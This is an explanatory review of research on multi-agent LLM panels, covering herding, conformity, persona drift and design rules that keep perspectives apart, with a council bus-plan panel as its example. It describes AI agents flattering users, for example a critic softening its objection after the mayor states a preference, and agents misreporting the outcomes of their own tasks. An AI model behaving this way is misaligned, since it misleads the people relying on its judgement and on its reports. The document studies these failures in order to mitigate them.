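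For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. The remaining agents belonged to 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each, where they acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song already had. In half of these worlds, the list was also in order of popularity. The researchers measured how far the final shares in a world, $p_w(i)$, departed from the shares among the independent agents, $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$:

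$$D = \sum_i p_w(i)\,\ln\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}.$$

$D$ is 0 when both groups of agents divide their support identically. It would be about 0.20 if independent agents split 50/30/20 among three bus plans and agents who could see the running count split 80/15/5.

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was also sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later results better than the songs' independent appeal did. Human choices moved back towards independent appeal over time in 15 of the 16 original worlds, while the models showed no reliable correction. Reasoning models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted.

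An individual agent can reasonably follow the count, because popularity is some evidence of quality. But later recommendations partly repeat earlier ones, so the count overstates how many agents judged the song for themselves. The comparison with people is loose, since the people listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics. A panel of three is too small for a long cascade, but if its agents speak in turn, the ethicist reads both the technologist's opinion and an analyst's reply that the technologist has already influenced.

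### Three ways a message can do damage

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, show that peer messages can harm an answer even when no agent is following the majority. They gave difficult mathematics and science questions to teams of ten identical agents without personas and let the agents revise their answers over three rounds. In a debate, each agent read the other nine agents' messages. In one control, the agents revised alone, and in another they read solutions to unrelated problems. A vote then decided the team's answer.

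| Questions and model | Revising alone | Reading unrelated text | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Science, Ministral-3-8B | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

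Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish three failures, one of which is *sycophantic conformity*, where agents adopt the most common answer. Qwen agents did so 85.5% of the time on science questions, but this figure includes cases where the majority was correct, so it does not measure sycophancy as defined here. Agreement among the Qwen agents was already 81.7% when they revised alone, and debate raised it to 90.1%.

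*Contextual fragility* means that extra text disrupts an agent's own reasoning. On mathematics, Ministral agents that had the right answer lost it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers. Agreement in the team was lower in debate than when the agents worked alone, so they were not joining a majority. Unrelated solutions alone lowered the team's accuracy by 17 points, and solutions to the actual problem lowered it by another 10.6. A long message from the technologist could similarly disrupt the analyst's calculation without persuading the analyst.

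The third failure, *consensus collapse*, occurs when a correct answer loses the vote. At least one Ministral agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the mathematics problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Discussion does not explain the whole gap, since one correct agent in ten would often lose a vote taken before any discussion. The gap is still a reason to look at minority answers before accepting the group's.

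### An early test with national personas

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney had noticed some of these problems in persona groups two years earlier. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (2024), they put GPT-3.5 agents with different national personas into groups of five to discuss questions from international opinion surveys. Each agent gave its opinion privately before and after the discussion. The researchers excluded agents whose first answers did not fit the survey results for their country.

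Comparing each agent's private answers from before and after the discussion shows whether its opinion changed or it only agreed in public. Some agents voiced a different opinion during the discussion and returned to their original one afterwards, which resembles a person giving way in public. When one agent disagreed with four who agreed with each other, it ended with a new private opinion in 53% of cases. But 29% of agents changed their opinion even in groups where all five began with the same one. Those changes cannot come from pressure by an opposing majority, and may come from new ideas in the discussion or simply from unstable opinions.

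The agent that opened the discussion sometimes changed its opinion after reading only who the participants were. In debates, where the instructions told agents to stand firm, an agent dropped its persona and spoke as a member of another nationality in 3.12% of messages, usually after the previous message had mentioned that nationality. The rate was 0.26% when the instructions told agents to collaborate. After a debate, 15.59% of private opinions matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion.

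Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a model does not clearly separate its role from the rest of the prompt, so every participant named there can activate associated opinions. This would explain why the opening speaker's opinion shifts without hearing an argument. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the exact rates are little evidence about current models, but asking agents for their opinions privately before and after a discussion is still a good way to check whether they have been persuaded.

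### The critic who flatters the user

The user can influence every agent on the panel at once. Suppose the council asks the ethicist to criticise the plan, and it replies, "Do not approve this until drivers and pedestrians have had a say." The mayor then adds, "I've promised these buses to voters and I'm keen to go ahead," and the ethicist writes, "Continued dialogue with drivers and residents will help make this exciting transition a success." The ethicist's objection has become advice on how to proceed, although its persona and the facts about the buses are the same.

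A test that only counts reversals of a yes-or-no answer would miss this. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it perspective sycophancy and has a grader compare the evaluations the model gives with and without knowing the user's preference. The grader gives a 5 if the preference has no substantive effect and a 1 if the evaluation leans heavily towards it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also labels each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, to avoid penalising justified agreement.

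A persona's wording can make sycophancy more likely. Across 13 small open models, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that agreeable personas tended to validate users' opinions more, though the effect varied widely in strength. For some models, an explicit persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. The council should therefore avoid words such as "supportive" and "constructive" in a critic's persona unless the critic is meant to be gentle.

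But a user's opinion can also be evidence. If the mayor thinks the depot has enough power, perhaps the mayor has spoken to the engineers. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate a rational change from sycophancy without needing a correct answer, which suits a question like the bus plan. Their starting point is Bayes' rule. For a claim $X$ and new evidence $E$, a model's own estimates imply the probability

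$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}.$$

Suppose the analyst gives a 40% chance that the plan will cut emissions. It considers a wind contract twice as likely if the plan will cut emissions (0.6) as if it won't (0.3), so after learning of the contract it should raise its estimate to 57%. If it gives 80% once the mayor says "I believe the plan will cut emissions", the contract does not account for the rise from 57% to 80%.

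Atwell and colleagues then compare a prompt with no opinion, one that attributes an opinion to a named third party, and one that attributes the same opinion to the user. The opinion should be equally good evidence whoever holds it, so they treat any extra shift towards it when it is the user's as sycophancy. They measure the shift in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, on moral judgements, cultural norms and forecasts of how conversations end.

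| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | -0.042 | 1.163 |

Starting from 50%, an extra shift of 0.075 leads to 52% and one of 1.163 to 76%. GPT-4o mini shifted mostly because someone held the opinion, and only slightly more when that person was the user. The smallest Llama model responded almost entirely to the user. Training it on Bayes-consistent answers cut its extra shift to 0.120 but raised its shift towards a third party's opinion to 0.657. On a panel, an agent trained this way would flatter the mayor less but give way to its peers more.

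The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger with a random first name, which is often false, so a small extra shift towards a mayor who knows the city may be reasonable. Sycophancy can also bring a model closer to the Bayesian answer by accident, when the model had updated too little on the evidence.

Systems that ask for confirmation at each step give the user more chances to cause such shifts. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models, all now outdated, judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, and contradicting the model changed 15.5% to 34%. On average, contradiction turned 19.4% of answers from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. These figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but Jittham reports 6.3, so the size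 of the harm is uncertain. But accuracy fell for all six models, even though the user never gave a reason for disagreeing.

### Is preference training the cause?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better, trains a second model to predict their choices, and then trains the language model to write answers the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones in a significant share of cases, and argues that collecting more comparisons cannot solve the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that the earlier evidence is mostly observational and does not show whether the learned scores, the training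 algorithm or both are responsible.

This explanation fits BASIL's finding that models give extra weight to the user's opinion, but it fits agents' behaviour towards one another less well. Hu and Qu's models abandoned correct answers when there was no speaker to please, Guo and colleagues' models gave way more when they were uncertain, and unrelated mathematics was enough to disrupt Ministral. Training to please people should also make models defer more to people than to other AI systems. But in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a wrong majority of AI peers produced 17.4% conformity, compared with 11.8% for a wrong human majority. That comparison is not decisive, because the human peers were not the user, and models discounted these peers less than other outsiders.

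Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that preference training causes the conformity in their teams, but they did not test this. Preference training could also be part of the reason models so readily accept unsupported statements in a prompt. A direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training. Guo and colleagues name the lack of this comparison as a gap in their own work, and no one has yet made it for groups of agents.

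The council could leave the mayor's preference out of the prompts as an easy precaution against flattery, but this would not stop the agents from adopting a claim from the vendor's brochure that all three of them repeat.

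## Discussion rules that keep perspectives apart

Part of the loss of perspectives comes from agents reading one another. A designer can limit this part by controlling what each agent reads, when it reads it, and what may change its stance. The rest of the loss occurs even when the same agents work alone, and preventing it would probably require a different model.

### First answers before any reading

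The easiest rule is to have every agent write its first answer before it sees anyone else's. Human groups do the same in the nominal group technique, where members write down their ideas independently before the discussion opens. In the bus panel, only the three first verdicts will be independent. Fadel and colleagues add that later rounds should then count as arguments, not votes.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule in open idea generation. In each of 50 separate sessions per topic, on 20 machine-learning topics, three agents discussed the topic and then wrote a research proposal. Blind writing made the opening turns more varied than in an ordinary discussion, but not the finished proposals. The table gives the proposals' Vendi Score, the effective number of different ideas among the 50 proposals on a topic, averaged over the topics.

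| Rule (all agents on DeepSeek-V3) | Senior researchers | First-year PhD students |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads everything | 3.13 | 2.24 |
| First round written blind | 2.67 | 2.20 |

Blind writing reduced variety on all 20 topics with senior personas but made almost no difference with student personas. Unlike the other format, the blind one also kept the leader agent out of the discussion until the fourth round.

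Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend blind writing because it did better than a third format, standard discussion. How much better is unclear, because their scores for standard discussion conflict. For senior personas on DeepSeek-V3, one comparison gives it a score of 3.09, while another implies 1.66. Blind writing scored well above the second figure but below the first. On GPT-5.1, where they ran all three formats with experts from different fields, blind writing scored 2.53, between standard discussion (1.66) and full visibility (2.82).

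The council should still collect blind first answers, but it shouldn't expect them to make the panel's final plan more original.

### Who reads whom, and who leads

Designers also choose which agents read which others' texts. In Fadel and colleagues' study, sparser networks kept more variance, but perhaps only because each agent read fewer texts. Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of team, which differed in the agents' rank as well as in who read whom.

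| Team | Score, all topics pooled | Score within one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers as equals | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| Senior leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Mixed ranks | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

The pooled scores also include differences between topics, which don't matter for a council discussing one question. Within a topic, the gap between the first and last rows is much smaller, and the leader-led teams drop from second place to near the bottom.

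Senior personas talking as equals scored slightly higher than junior ones (2.95 versus 2.87 with open-ended instructions), so seniority alone doesn't explain the low scores. Directive instructions ("focus on X") made no significant difference.

Chen and colleagues' transcripts suggest how a leader narrows the range of ideas. In one session, the leader assigned a collaborator the limitations and ethics of brain imaging, but the collaborator began with "Building on Collaborator 1's point" and praised a combination of two scanning methods. The final proposal combined the themes the leader had named at the start, and its title did not mention ethics. Similarly deferential openings appeared in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and explicit pushback in fewer than 1%. The collaborators also wrote only about 340 words per session, compared with 1,200 for the student teams, so shorter discussions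 may explain part of the narrowing.

The same thing could easily happen to an ethicist on the bus panel if the technologist speaks first and assigns the topics. The staff can prevent this by setting each agent's task themselves and giving no agent authority over the others.

Larger panels can also use Chen and colleagues' subgroup format, in which the program splits the agents at random in every round and each agent reads only what its own subgroups have written. These discussions contained the most criticism in their later turns. The format needs at least four agents to make two pairs, so it would suit a bus panel of five. Without subgroups, going from three agents to seven raised the within-topic score only slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32.

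### Names, roles and speaking order

An agent can treat a message differently depending on who wrote it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, describe an agent in a debate as updating its belief with one weight for its own earlier answer and another for its peers' answers. They propose removing every marker that shows which answer is whose, so that the agent has to give both the same weight. They also define an Identity Bias Coefficient, which measures how far an agent tends to follow its peer rather than itself. Across several models and benchmarks, agents deferred too much to their peers far more often than they held too strongly to their own answers, so anonymity should usually make agents a little more likely to keep their answers.

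Hiding agents' names won't keep their perspectives apart by itself. In the ordinary discussions that Fadel and colleagues ran, agents saw their peers only as numbers, without roles or stances, and most of the variance still disappeared. Those agents did know which text was their own, so this was not the full anonymity that Choi and colleagues propose, but even with full anonymity, agents could still see which view the majority held.

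Roles are also hard to hide in an expert panel, because the content of a message often reveals them. A message about pedestrians' consent obviously comes from the ethicist. Showing roles would help if the technologist knew more about sensors than the other agents, since its claims about them would deserve more weight. But all three agents may run on the same model, and then they have the same knowledge. The council could hide roles during the discussion, require each agent to state the grounds for its claims, and restore the roles in the transcript that people read.

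Names can also affect the speaking order by accident. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), where agents debate the provisions of a constitution, the software ran the agents in alphabetical order of their file names. On the bus panel, that would make the analyst speak first and the technologist last in every round. Having all agents write at once or shuffling the order solves the problem.

### What counts as a reason to move

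Designers can give a persona a standard for changing its mind. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the "Rigorous Auditor" may change its answer only after finding "a genuine logical error" in its own reasoning. The "Balanced Analyst" requires substantive reasoning, "not mere popularity", and the "Intuitive Challenger" is designed to be susceptible to confident-sounding arguments.

The auditor's standard suits questions with a correct answer. An ethicist who applied it to the bus plan might never change its view, because new facts about who bears the risk are not logical errors in the old argument. The analyst's standard suits the council better. Staff could also require an agent to name the fact or argument that changed its view, which would at least make unexplained changes easy to spot.

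Fadel and colleagues went further and built three strategies into the discussion itself.

**Private Anchor** keeps a private view apart from the public one.

1. Each agent writes a private reply that no other agent reads. From the third round, it writes a second one independently.
2. The program sets a self-trust value $\alpha$ between 0.75 and 0.95. It uses 0.95 for everyone in round 2. It returns to 0.95 whenever at least two of the agents that this agent reads, and at least a quarter of them, have moved the same way by following the group. Otherwise, $\alpha$ is higher if the two private replies agree and the agent reports high confidence.
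3. The program computes an anchor, $A_i = \alpha_i y_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,\bar q_i$, where $y_i$ is the agent's private stance and $\bar q_i$ is the average public stance of the agents it reads.
4. A judge model compares the agent's next private answer with the anchor. If they differ, it decides whether the agent gave a reason or merely followed the group. The program keeps moves of the second kind out of the anchor.
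5. The prompt for the public reply shows $\alpha$ as a percentage and tells the agent to lean on its own view.

If the sustainability analyst's private stance is -2/3 and the other two agents' public stances are +2/3, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 puts the analyst's anchor at about -0.53. The analyst's public prompt includes only a percentage between 75 and 95 and an instruction to trust itself, so the analyst never sees the anchor. Each agent requires four or five model calls per round, which is a lot of calls for such a small addition to the prompt.

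**Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate** (OBMRD) changes how an agent reads the others' arguments and when they can move it.

1. The program removes names and merges texts that say nearly the same thing, so that ten agents repeating the point about coal look like one.
2. It groups the remaining texts by side, shuffles each group and adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason.
3. If a side has shrunk to 30% or less, both among the agents this one reads and in the whole group, the program shows that side's texts from the previous two rounds again.
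4. The agent answers twice, once with the arguments in favour first and once with those against first. Its stance changes only if both answers move it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two moves.
5. If an agent that is not neutral has kept its stance for two rounds, a writer without a persona argues the opposite side. The agent then answers once more, knowing that this is a devil's-advocate exercise.

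The two-order test in step 4 matters because the order of arguments can change a model's answer. Write $\Delta^{(1)}$ and $\Delta^{(2)}$ for the changes that the two answers propose. The change that counts is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta^{(1)})\,\min\big(|\Delta^{(1)}|,|\Delta^{(2)}|\big) & \text{if both have the same sign,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the analyst at -2/3 moves to 0 when the case for the buses comes first, but only to -1/3 when the case against comes first. Its new stance is then -1/3. If it moves under only one of the two orders, its stance remains -2/3.

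**Role-Grounding Reasoning** is much simpler and needs no extra model calls. Before giving its view, each agent writes a one-sentence observation from its own role, and it must then reason from that observation. The prompt also rules out agreement as a reason. The bus panel's ethicist might write, "The people who cross outside the depot every morning have not heard of this plan."

### How much variance the strategies kept

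Fadel and colleagues ran each strategy on the same 108 combinations of model, topic, random set-up and network as their ordinary discussions. They measured Private Anchor twice, once on the public replies and once on the private ones.

| Strategy | Variance in round 10 | Runs with more variance than ordinary discussion | Runs classed as ending on one side | Average round when variance had halved |
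|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.113 | – | 53 | 2.84 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 46 | 3.88 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 of 108 | 36 | 2.85 |
| OBMRD | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 5 | 3.95 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 47 | 3.64 |

All the strategies kept more variance in most runs, and all but the private replies delayed its halving by about one round. But by round 10, the variance had still halved in 84 to 104 of the 108 runs, depending on the strategy, compared with 105 without any strategy. Agents working alone ended at 0.324, so even OBMRD recovered only about half of the variance lost in discussion.

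OBMRD's advantage over ordinary discussion was as large in round 10 as in round 2, at about 0.11. The advantage of Private Anchor's public replies shrank from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.066 in round 10. Private Anchor was therefore ahead of OBMRD in round 2, which matters to a council that plans only one exchange of views. Role-Grounding Reasoning's advantage also shrank, from 0.105 to 0.074, but it did well for the resources it used. It also made the agents' roles much easier to recognise, although the runs where roles became clearest did not reliably keep the most variance.

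The strategies helped most where ordinary discussion had collapsed completely. In the ten runs where discussion had reduced variance no further than the solo loss, the strategies left less variance in 35 of 40 comparisons. Some of this is regression to the mean, because a run that happened to end with high variance will probably end with less when repeated under any rules.

OBMRD's lead should be treated with some caution. The model that scored the stances also took part in OBMRD and Private Anchor, so the measured gains of both are not independent of the scorer. The researchers chose the 30% threshold after trying three values on the same runs, because it was the only one that preserved a minority to the end. OBMRD also made agents more moderate. In runs that had ended in total consensus, the typical distance from neutral fell from 1.00 to 0.54. The devil's-advocate step may be responsible,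 but nobody has tested OBMRD's parts separately.

### Devil's advocates

A designer can also give one agent the standing job of opposing the group. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarizes research on human groups, in which assigned criticism leads to more thorough analysis than uncritical consensus, but people often argue weakly for positions they don't hold, and a permanent antagonist strains the team.

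An agent may stop opposing the others even though it has no working relationships to protect. *Can AI agents make law?* included an adversary persona called Hegemon among six agents who decided by majority vote. Depending on the underlying model, Hegemon voted against between 0% and 94% of the provisions. With Mistral, it opposed none in any of the four sessions. One vote could not defeat a provision, so a reader of the final constitution could not tell whether Hegemon had opposed it. The council should therefore record every agent's stance in every round.

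A rate of 94% is not obviously better, because an agent that rejects nearly everything gives the council little idea which provisions are bad. OBMRD's version seems more useful, because it appears only when an agent has stopped changing its position and doesn't have to maintain a role. On the bus panel, a separate agent could write the best case against whichever plan is ahead after the first answers.

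Telling all the agents to disagree is a poor substitute for giving them distinct perspectives. In Yao's follow-up test, it added opinions without widening their range. Asking for wider coverage mostly added conditions and caveats to existing positions, which a council might still want but which don't replace a missing perspective.

### When to stop

Some designs continue the discussion until all agents agree, which is the worst rule for keeping perspectives apart. Stopping when no agent changes position is also too late. In earlier runs by Fadel and colleagues, agents typically settled after about six rounds, when most of the variance had already disappeared.

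A fixed, low limit on rounds works better. In an ordinary discussion, the variance had halved by about the third round, and the strategies delayed this by roughly one round. Fadel and colleagues recommend capping the number of rounds whatever the strategy, because delaying the loss doesn't help if the discussion continues until it happens. The bus panel's agents could first answer without seeing each other's answers, then reply once and give a final statement. Staff could add a round if the last one raised a consideration new to the panel.

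The most pessimistic evidence comes from much longer conversations. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three instances of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic, roles or a goal. The researchers told each agent only that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could do as it liked. They split each conversation into blocks of ten rounds, computed an embedding for each block, and measured how far each block was from the first block of the same run and how far separate runs were from each other at the same point. The agents kept using new words, but in the second half of the conversations their text was still close in meaning to the first block, at an average distance of 0.192 on a scale where 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

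They then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds:

- **Text generation:** temperature, reply length, and a method that penalizes resemblance to recent messages
- **Memory:** removing it, or selecting more varied memories
- **Prompts:** personas, assigned roles and instructions to avoid repetition
- **Models:** mixing model families, using versions with fewer safety restrictions, steering a model away from sycophancy, and training one to produce varied text
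- **Set-up:** more or fewer agents, other software frameworks, and unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds

None of these interventions reliably restored a wider range of coherent content. Training for variety made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated different nonsense. Raising the temperature to its maximum multiplied one model's vocabulary by 36 but reduced its range of meaning. A single model talking to itself levelled off in a similar way, which fits the losses Fadel and colleagues found in agents working alone.

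The personas included short descriptions of thinking styles and long biographies of the scholars Herbert Simon, Judea Pearl and Deborah Mayo. Another set-up gave agents the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", whose job was to prevent early consensus. These roles significantly reduced the distance between runs on three of four models. But the role prompts also told every agent to act as an AI researcher, so it is not surprising that separate runs became more alike.

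These results carry over only weakly to a short expert panel. The bus panel has a set question and perhaps three rounds, and it should stay close to its starting subject. The first of the two distances treats moving away from that subject as diversity, so an agent that wandered off to poetry would score higher than one that kept talking about buses. Kong and colleagues' Vendi Score, which doesn't depend on the starting point, fell only from 0.716 to 0.696 between the first and last thirds of the conversations. Most conditions had three runs per model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits. It is good evidence against letting agents talk indefinitely in the hope of new ideas, but weak evidence about what personas do in the first few rounds.

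### Mixed model families

The only remedy that both Kong et al. and Chen et al. tried was running the agents on different models, and their results differed. In the conversations without a topic, mixing GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 did not widen the range within a run, and separate runs became slightly more alike.

In the research-proposal task, Chen and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The interdisciplinary teams' within-topic score rose 34%, from 2.20 to 2.94. Leader-led teams gained 15% and student teams lost 4%, but neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that mixing models helps where authority holds ideas back and does not help student teams.

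Their larger test contradicts the second half of that claim. Over all 20 topics, student teams with mixed models scored 3.40, while those using only DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.76. The mixed teams did better on 19 topics. The smaller test used only five topics, with 25 sessions per topic instead of 50. Because the Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of proposals, the smaller test probably understated the benefit for every kind of team.

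The proposal task is closer to the council's task because it has a set topic and a few rounds, so mixing models is worth trying on the bus panel. It might also weaken a default view that all three agents would otherwise share. The staff should rotate the models among the roles, or they won't know whether an objection came from the ethicist persona or the model behind it.

### The cost of firmness

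If each agent repeated its first answer in every round, the panel would keep all its variance and score better than any strategy described here, but the agents would not be deliberating and the panel would learn nothing from the discussion. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments, and they acknowledge that a strategy may only make agents less responsive.

The two-order test illustrates the problem. Suppose the technologist mentions the wind-power contract, a good reason that leads the analyst to change its answer in 70% of attempts. If the answers in the two orders are independent, both will change only 49% of the time, so the test blocks a warranted change about half the time. It also blocks many random changes, and you can't tell from variance alone which kind it blocked more often.

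Kong and colleagues found an extreme case when they adjusted the internal activity of a small Llama model to make it less sycophantic. The model's preference for answers that matched a user's stance fell by 58%. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the adjusted model began its reply with "No" but then called the statement a fact.

The council can test its rules before the real discussion. In one trial run, staff could give the analyst the wind contract. In another, they could give it only two messages that support the plan without a reason. The analyst should change its estimate in the first run and keep it in the second. If it keeps its estimate in both runs, the rules are too strict.

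## Checking whether an assigned perspective appears in the output

Good personas and discussion rules make it more likely that the ethicist's concerns reach the council, but the staff still have to read the text to find out whether they did. Testing a persona before the debate, as described earlier, covers only what goes into the prompt. The table lists six checks on the output, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, and the stronger checks take more work.

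| Check | What goes in | What comes out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | A question such as "Did you keep to your role?" | The agent's own report | The agent can answer from its persona text, whatever it wrote in the debate |
| Judge model | The persona and the agent's messages | A consistency score | Bland messages contradict nothing, so they can score well |
| Blind guess | Messages without names or role labels | How often a reader or classifier names the right role | Typical vocabulary gives the role away even when the argument is empty |
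| Expected considerations | Unlabelled messages and a list written beforehand | Which considerations are present | The list can omit good points, and the model might have raised the listed ones anyway |
| Probe questions | Questions about the persona's priorities after each round | The round in which the answers change | An agent can answer correctly and still never raise the point in the debate |
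| Removal or swap | New runs with one persona deleted or exchanged | The difference between the runs | Random variation can look like an effect of the persona |

### Asking the agent

An agent's own report is most useful for identifying its verdict. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, the agents' own stance labels and the scoring model gave closely correlated measures (0.89) of how much variance a group lost beyond its solo reference. The two measures differed in only 8 of 108 runs on whether the group had lost any variance beyond that reference.

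Even an agent's stated verdict may not follow from what it argued. In Merrill and Srivastava's simulated meetings, between 31% and 93% of votes fitted the speaker's earlier comments, depending on the model and set-up.

Agents' reports of what they have done are less reliable. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out web tasks, such as ordering food, for simulated users. In runs that scored lower than the same model had with the original instruction, the agent's final message misreported the outcome in 45% of the tasks that asked for information and 26% of those that asked for an action. An ethicist agent that has to report whether it raised the pedestrians' consent may also get this wrong because the persona in its prompt mentions consent.

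### Consistency scores from a judge model

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define two scores that a judge model can compute from a transcript. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the agent's $T$ messages $r_t$ with its persona $P$:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t),$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they are not. Line-to-line consistency compares each message with all the agent's earlier ones, and a conflict with any of them gives the message a 0.

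Both scores suit the simulated patients and students that the researchers designed them for. A patient with severe depression who becomes cheerful after one reply clearly no longer fits the persona. When the researchers trained models to score well on such measures, inconsistency fell by more than 55%. But a judge model provided both the training signal and the final score, so the models may partly have learned to produce responses that this judge rates as consistent.

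Both scores are likely to miss a panel's ethicist that contributes nothing from ethics. Suppose its three messages are "I share the concern about charging", "A phased plan sounds sensible" and "I can support this compromise." A judge that looks for conflicts would give the ethicist a perfect 1 on both scores, because none of these messages contradicts the persona or another message.

### Why a missing perspective is harder to notice than a contradicted one

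Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text, but to notice an omission they have to know beforehand what should have been there.

*PersonaCUABench* gives an idea of how common omissions are. GPT-5.6-terra played 44 simulated users, each with a detailed profile, and was told to write so that a reader could tell what kind of person had sent the message. A second instance of the model then read only the user's messages and rated 11 dimensions of the profile as clearly expressed, weakly expressed, not expressed or contradicted. On average, the messages clearly expressed 15.4% of the dimensions, and in a third of the dialogues they clearly expressed none.

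Contradictions were much rarer. The judge found at least one in 11.1% of the dialogues, but only 329 of roughly 29,300 individual ratings (about 1%) were contradictions. A check that counted only contradictions would have given these users a nearly perfect score. About half of the contradictions involved domain experts who asked for a brief answer even though their profiles said they wanted every detail.

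The 15.4% is not a failure rate, because someone ordering dinner has little reason to mention their eyesight, and the instructions also told the users not to list their traits. An omission on the bus panel matters only when the missing point is relevant to the plan, so the staff need a list of relevant considerations as well as the full persona.

The judge's ratings also need some care. Two people rated a sample of 792 dialogues and agreed with the judge on whether a dimension was clearly expressed in 90.7% and 88.1% of cases. This looks better than it is, because somebody who always answered "not clearly expressed" would have agreed about 85% of the time if the sample resembled the full set. Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement:

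$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it was 0.59 for one annotator and 0.54 for the other, which is moderate. The same model also wrote and judged the messages, so it may have recognised hints that a person would miss.

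In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether judges notice omissions. Their system simulates household finances. They planted one known error in each of 100 persona descriptions based on survey data, then checked whether the judge lowered the relevant score by at least one point out of five. The table leaves out a few invalid replies.

| Planted error | DeepSeek Flash lowered the score | GLM Flash lowered the score |
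|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 76% | 96% |
| Changed fact | 72% | 100% |
| Unsupported addition | 44% | 96% |
| Omission | 8% (2 of 24) | 100% (24 of 24) |

The usual validation would not have revealed this difference. On the original descriptions, both judges came within one point of the average of six human raters on 94% of scores. But for coverage, the score that an omission should lower, the human raters averaged 4.985 out of 5 and both judges averaged 5, so a program that always gave 5 would have matched the human raters on coverage just as well.

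GLM Flash was sensitive, but when a description contained a contradiction, it often lowered the scores for unrelated qualities too, and only 58% of those scores stayed at 4 or above. The experiment also used short descriptions rather than debates, where a point could appear in any of several messages. The council's staff can test their own judge in a similar way by deleting the ethicist's point about consent from a copy of the transcript. If the score doesn't fall, that judge can't be relied on to find missing perspectives.

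### Role readability

Role readability is how accurately a reader or classifier can identify a text's assigned role from the text alone. Fadel and colleagues measured it with a simple classifier based only on which words a text contains, with more weight given to words that few other texts use. They trained it on four fifths of the texts, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until it had classified every text once.

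Four of the 25 agents were shop owners, so always guessing "shop owner" would be right 16% of the time. At round 10 of an ordinary discussion, the classifier was right 17.8% of the time. The agents' prompts contained their roles in every round, but the nurse and the accountant were using practically the same words.

Accuracy rose to 74.2% with Role-Grounding Reasoning, the strategy in which each agent starts from an observation of its own. It was higher than in ordinary discussion in all 108 comparisons. The paper doesn't specify whether the classifier also read the opening observation. If it did, some of the gain may be trivial, because an accountant agent that opens with a remark about invoices would be easy to identify even if it then repeated the group's argument.

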